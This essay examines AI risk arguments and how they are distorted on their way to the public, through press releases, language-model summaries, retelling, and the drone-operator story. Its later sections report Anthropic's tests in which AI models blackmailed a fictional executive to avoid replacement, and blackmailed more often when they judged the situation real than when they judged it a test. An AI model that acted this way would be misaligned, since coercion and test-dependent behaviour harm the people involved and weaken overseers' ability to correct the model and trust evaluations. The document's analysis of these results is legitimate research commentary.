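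If both statements are about instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim is the weak point. Existing programs already play Go better than any human, but they are harmless because they consider only the game. A dangerous Go program would have to think more widely and realise, for example, "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off". Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could think of that would never think, "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." They still accept that powerful instrumental AI could cause very serious damage. One of them also posted the argument on LessWrong, as *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, hoping readers would catch anything the two had missed.

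Häggström replies that the program could consider both thoughts. Its only standard for comparing goals is its current goal, so it would check whether adopting a new one would lead to more victories at Go. Usually it wouldn't, and the program would keep the old goal. All of this is instrumental reasoning, so the argument doesn't need a second kind of intelligence.

Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the orthogonality thesis treats intelligence as independent of goals but not of moral reasoning. On this view, a superintelligence could write excellent papers on ethics without caring about their conclusions.

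Bostrom had already allowed for this in a 2003 paper. Its abstract says that a superintelligence could surpass people in "the quality of its moral thinking", and that its designers would have to specify its motivations. But Bostrom also defined superintelligence as including "general wisdom", and few people would call a machine wise if it turned everyone into paperclips. This vocabulary could easily have suggested Müller and Cannon's objection.

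The argument can be restated without the word "intelligence":

1. People may build a machine that is far better than they are at achieving almost any kind of goal, and they may be unable to control it.
2. A machine could in principle be that good at achieving goals and have a goal that is disastrous for people.
3. There is therefore a serious risk that people will build an uncontrollable machine with a disastrous goal.

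The charge of equivocation becomes much weaker, because "good at achieving goals" means the same thing in both premises. This skill would have to include understanding people, and perhaps ethics, but the machine wouldn't have to act on its understanding of ethics.

The plain version makes it easier to see a different gap, though, which was already in the original argument. The second premise is only that something is possible in principle, but the conclusion is that there is a serious risk. All the air in a room could in principle gather in one corner, but the chance is too small to be a serious risk. The argument needs another premise, that people trying to build a useful machine are reasonably likely to end up with one that has a disastrous goal. Many AI risk researchers would accept that premise and offer evidence for it, but it doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis.

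Some of the better objections also apply to the missing premise. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral considerations may be closely connected with learning in general. If so, developers who built a highly capable machine might usually get a fairly moral one. The orthogonality thesis could still be true, since highly capable machines without morals would still be possible, but a disaster would be less likely.

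A more ambitious objection is that a superintelligence would have to be moral. According to Häggström, this would require objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn and would then be compelled to act on. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that such truths exist. Only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements motivate people.

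Dung thinks internalism wouldn't protect us even if it were true, because it is about what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone. An internalist can conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

### What counts as a goal?

"Goal" is harder to test this way, because it is already a plain word. Instrumental convergence implies that a clever AI would usually try to keep its final goal unchanged. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems was a worthier aim and switch to it.

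Häggström answered that the machine's goal would then have been, all along, to make paperclips until something worthier came along, not to maximise them. But if any goal that an agent gives up on reflection was never its final goal, then agents keep their final goals more or less by definition, and we can't use that to predict how a real machine would behave. Häggström later admitted that the answer "has a bit of circularity to it", because it depends on stable final goals being possible, which is part of the theory Lindenfors was questioning.

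The word "goal" can mean at least two things. In a loose sense, a system has a goal if its behaviour follows a certain kind of pattern, and Dung uses a notion like this for both current and future AI. In a stricter sense, a goal is a fixed target against which the system compares all its options. A machine would have a reason to protect a strict goal, but with only a loose goal it might drift from one pattern to another without resisting. Showing that AI systems have goals in the loose sense, and then concluding that they will defend them as if they were strict, would be equivocation.

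Bostrom argued in 2003 that a superintelligence would have reason to keep a goal, but only if it had an explicit set of goals with "a clearly identified top goal". Human beings may have no top goal, so the argument needn't apply to them. A warning that goes straight from "AI has goals" to "AI will stop us from changing them" leaves this condition out.

Whether AI systems will meet the condition depends on how developers build them. Dung points out that developers can use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for certain results, to make a system very good at earning almost any kind of reward. Some video game programs have learned to move in circles indefinitely because it earned them points. Dung suggests that the rewards determine such a system's final goal in the loose sense. But the maze agent shows that a system can learn a different goal from the one it was rewarded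 for. Neither example shows that a system would protect its goal from change.

An AI risk argument that uses the phrase "has a goal" could be put more usefully as, "If a machine judges every plan by one fixed aim, it will usually reject plans to change that aim." People can follow this without training in philosophy, and then ask whether the machines that companies are building work that way. Replacing "has a goal" with "wants something" or "is trying to do something" wouldn't help, because those phrases are just as ambiguous.

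## How do errors build up between the paper and the reader?

Even an accurate plain version of an AI risk argument can change on its way to the public, because most people don't get it from its author. A researcher summarizes a paper in an abstract, a press officer turns that into a press release, and a journalist turns the release into a story. Somebody then asks a chatbot for a summary or tells a friend about it. Each version is usually shorter than the one before, and the people producing it often haven't read the paper.

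### Press releases

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) checked whether exaggeration in science news starts before journalists write their stories. They compared 462 press releases about health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the original papers and with 668 news stories.

They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice more direct than the paper's, causal claims stronger than the paper's, and conclusions about humans, based on research on animals, cells or simulations, that went further than the paper's. For example, "drinking wine increases cancer risk" is a stronger claim than "drinking wine might increase cancer risk", which is stronger than saying the two are associated.

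| Exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories, if the release had it | News stories, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These rates imply that about 70% of the news stories with exaggerated causal claims followed a press release that already had one. Journalists also added some exaggeration of their own. Scientists approve most university press releases, so they share responsibility for the exaggeration in them.

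The study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated stories. Some papers may be easy to exaggerate, so press officers and journalists may make the same mistake independently. But Sumner and colleagues cite other evidence that journalists rely heavily on press releases.

Exaggeration didn't seem to get the universities much more news coverage. Of the releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Releases that included a caveat about a causal claim did no worse than those without one. Caveats were rare, though, and press officers may have added them mainly to releases they already expected to interest journalists.

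Press officers may also be able to overstate findings less often. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that causal overstatement in press releases became less common after academics studied health news, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the research caused the change.

### Summaries by language models

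Readers who skip the news story may ask a chatbot to summarise the paper. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten language models. They counted a summary's conclusion as broader than the original if it changed the past tense to the present, turned a finding into a recommendation, or turned a limited claim into a generic, which is a statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most".

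One abstract reported that, in young people with type 2 diabetes, a weekly drug at either of two doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo for 26 weeks. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, which leaves out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts each of four models made broader. Twenty of the abstracts already had a general conclusion, so a model could broaden at most 80.

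| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have encouraged it, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this.

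Their own paper also shows how an error can start with the author. It describes LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely to contain a general conclusion than the abstracts. That figure is a ratio of odds, which compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. With the simple request, 89 of the model's summaries had a general conclusion, compared with 20 of the abstracts. Without the paper's statistical adjustments, the two ratios are

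odds: (89 ÷ 11) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) ≈ 32

frequency: 89 ÷ 20 ≈ 4.5

Most readers would take "39 times more likely" to be about frequency, so a journalist who quoted it accurately would still mislead them. The same applies to the abstract's statement that models were "nearly five times more likely" than human experts to generalise when summarising the same medical articles. The models did generalise more often than the experts, but it must have been less than five times as often.

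Some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted are fairly harmless. One model changed a finding that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats to the claim that it "does not" increase them. Peters and Chin-Yee also treat the original text as correct, so their method can't detect a mistake that was already in it. For example, a model that copied the unqualified version of instrumental convergence from Bostrom's abstract would count as accurate.

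All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may be quite different for current ones. Nobody seems to have repeated the full test on the latest models or run it on AI risk papers.

### Who takes a claim as general

A generic does less harm if readers supply the missing limits themselves. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested whether they do, using 192 laypeople, 240 people with postgraduate degrees, and 50 runs each of ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. All of them rated 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine on five-point scales. Some conclusions were generics, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." Others were in the past tense, or included "might" or "the study suggests".

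Psychologists rated the generics as applying less widely than laypeople did, by 0.32 points, and biomedical researchers did so by 0.48. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them as applying more widely than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points, and as much more credible, by 1.05 and 0.69 points.

Experts from other fields didn't differ significantly from laypeople, though there were few such experts. Knowing the subject may therefore matter more than general scientific training. If the same is true of AI, a safety researcher who writes "AI systems resist shutdown" might mean that some systems did so in certain tests, while a biologist or a legislator takes it as a statement about AI systems in general.

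The past tense seems to be an easy remedy. Across all the groups, it lowered ratings of a conclusion's scope by 0.36 points and made the conclusion slightly more credible. Hedging with "might" or "suggests" had a similar effect on scope but lowered credibility by 0.14 points. "The models resisted shutdown in these tests" may therefore be better than "AI models might resist shutdown", at least for reporting an experiment.

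The participants also chose the wording they thought best for a typical research finding. Only 6% chose the bare generic, an unhedged general claim, but ChatGPT-5 chose it in 52% of its answers. Both people and DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests". But an earlier version of DeepSeek had broadened the findings in many of its summaries, so the wording a model chooses when asked may be a poor guide to how it writes.

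### Retelling from person to person

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) set up 15 chains of about ten people to discuss triclosan, a common antibacterial chemical whose safety is disputed. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles with different views of the chemical, then talked freely about it with the second person, who talked to the third, and so on.

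In one typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the second conversation and three reached the last, all in distorted form. People also added seven new pieces, two of which reached the last conversation.

After the first few people, each piece of information had about a 20% chance of disappearing every time somebody passed the message on. If the "if" in an AI risk argument disappears at the same rate, its chance of surviving five retellings is

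0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Alarming statements lasted longer than reassuring ones. In the curves Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, about 24% of the negative statements and 11% of the positive ones remained by the tenth position in the chain. A message that started with equal numbers of each would be about 69% negative by then.

Speakers also tended to drop the parts of the message that didn't fit their own opinion, so people who considered triclosan dangerous left out reassuring parts and people who were less worried left out alarming ones. The correlation was only 0.25, so a speaker's opinion was far from the only influence.

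The evidence that these messages changed the listeners' minds is weaker than it looks. Moussaïd and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between how much a person's rating of the danger changed and how far the message was from their initial rating. But they calculated both numbers by subtracting the initial rating, so the correlation would be 0.5 even if the initial rating, the final rating and the message were unrelated, provided they varied equally. They also had to base the initial rating on people's opinions of chemicals in food and cosmetics, because the participants knew nothing about triclosan.

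A much larger experiment by Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim also found a drift towards the negative. In the study, with data from 11,000 participants, people retold news stories that others had already summarised (Penn Today). The American Marketing Association (2022) reports that factual details declined and opinions increased as the stories passed from person to person.

Some of this loss comes from shortening the text, and some comes from summarizing other summaries. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019) separated the two effects by having some people shorten medical abstracts in stages, each working from the previous summary, while others cut the original straight to the final length. The summaries made in stages kept fewer key phrases. They were especially likely to lose the study's outcomes and conclusions, while less important details became more prominent.

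However, when the intermediate summaries were good, the final versions were less distorted than those made directly from the original. An AI risk researcher may therefore prevent some errors by writing a careful one-paragraph summary, if other people work from it.

### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In the story, a drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes refused it permission to attack, so it killed the operator. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it from attacking.

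The story is close to the AI risk argument about shutdown, and it contains no jargon. It was fictional, but DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* quotes Hamilton as saying, "We were training it in simulation." The main error was therefore in the talk, before any journalist heard it.

Other people repeated the error and sometimes added to it. The society's report of the conference, which Willison (2023) quotes, described what "one simulated test saw". The Guardian (2023) at first called it "a virtual test staged by the US military". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) reproduces a widely shared tweet that said the AI "started attacking the human operators" and mentioned the simulation only in an attached screenshot. The website of the radio station 98.7 The River (2023) called the story an "incident".

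The word "simulation" may have added to the confusion. Most readers would probably imagine a computer program, but Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that he initially thought Hamilton meant people around a table talking through a scenario.

On 2 June, the society published a correction in which Hamilton admitted he had misspoken and called the story a "thought experiment" from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson told reporters that the Air Force had never run such a simulation (Navy Times, 2023). Some outlets, including Al Arabiya, put the denial in their headlines (*US Air Force denies reports of AI-controlled drone simulation that ‘killed’ operator*, 2023).

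The correction was quick, but it didn't reach every copy. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, describes an Instagram video from the same day claiming that a drone in training "had a mind of its own". An email list's archive still has The Guardian's original text. Shanahan thought "the damage was done", but this is one person's impression. Nobody seems to have measured how many people who saw the story also saw the correction, or what they believed afterwards.

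### Blackmail in an invented company

In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page safety report, which described the model blackmailing an engineer in a fictional scenario. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published the next month, reported fuller tests of 16 models from several companies.

Each model acted as an email assistant at a fictional company. In the main test, the researchers gave the model a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. The model then learned from emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario to imply that blackmail was the only way for the model to protect its goal, though nobody told it to blackmail anyone.

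The test was run 100 times on each model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4o in 15%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in none. The average across the 16 models was about 62%. It fell to about 33% when the models faced replacement but had no conflicting goal. When they faced neither replacement nor a conflicting goal, none of them blackmailed anyone.

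The headlines left out most of these conditions. Axios' headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), includes none of them. eWeek's headline, *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*, includes the threat of replacement but not the fictional setting. Both articles explain below the headline that the emails were invented.

The headline of *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) attributes the finding to an Anthropic study and adds "when their goals or existence is threatened". The "or" is wrong, because the 96% comes from the test in which both were under threat. When replacement was the only threat, the highest rate was 86%. "Up to" is accurate, but it gives readers the worst result without the range.

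None of the three headlines mentions that the researchers had closed off the alternatives, which is probably the most important condition. Anthropic reports that the models preferred ethical ways to achieve their goals when they had any. An early article in Fortune (2025) did explain this restriction, saying that the scenario left the model with "only two real options".

A headline has room for one condition, though not for all of them. "AI models blackmailed a fictional executive in tests" is only eight words long, and it uses the past tense instead of making a claim about AI models in general.

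Alarming headlines could also affect what companies publish. Another Fortune article (2025) asked whether the backlash would discourage other AI companies from being as open as Anthropic. If it did, the public would hear less about dangerous behaviour, whether or not the models had become safer.

### Does distortion always make the risk sound bigger?

These studies are better at finding exaggeration than understatement. Sumner and colleagues reported no rates for press releases that made a finding sound weaker. Peters and Chin-Yee counted summaries with narrower conclusions than the original. Most models produced far fewer of these than summaries with broader conclusions, but Claude 2 narrowed the conclusions of 13 of 200 abstracts and broadened only 10.

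People have also retold the blackmail tests in ways that make the risk sound smaller. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* says the result "sounds terrifying until you understand the contrived setup". The setup was contrived, as Anthropic acknowledges, but a reader who remembers only that will miss two other results.

Instructions didn't reliably prevent blackmail. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. Anthropic points out that these statements may not reflect what actually influenced the model's behaviour, but the result is still a reason not to assume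 that a model would behave better outside a test.

Reassuring statements can also go out of date. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Anyone who repeats that now should add the date, because OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked another company.

Even an explanation of the result can mislead readers in either direction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic now attributes the blackmail mainly to training on text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. If that is right, the tests are weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, because the model may have been imitating a familiar plot rather than reasoning that a shutdown would interfere with its goal. But a reader who concludes that it was only imitating fiction could underestimate the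 danger, since a real executive would receive the same threat whatever the cause.

The drone correction can mislead people in a similar way. Hamilton withdrew the claim that anyone had run the simulation, but still called the outcome "plausible". Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, told DefenseScoop about a real program that learned to pause Tetris just before it lost. He thought such systems were much more likely to exploit their instructions than to understand their situation and turn on their controllers. People who hear only that the drone story was false may not realise that real programs have exploited their instructions.

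How a message changes may depend on who passes it on. Moussaïd and colleagues simulated longer chains and found that even a balanced message gradually came to match the opinions of a like-minded group. The simulation assumes that speakers distort the message and listeners adopt part of it, so it illustrates the idea more than tests it. If the idea is right, an AI paper's message could become more frightening as it spreads among people who already fear AI, and more reassuring among people who don't.

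*Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* found that reassurance can spread further than warnings. Players in a network could signal to their neighbours that they were safe or in danger from a possible disaster. When a disaster was coming, false "safe" signals spread further than true warnings in the first round. Warnings spread further in later rounds, after players had some experience. The players were passing on simple signals rather than an argument, but the first round is the closer comparison for an AI catastrophe because nobody has been through one.
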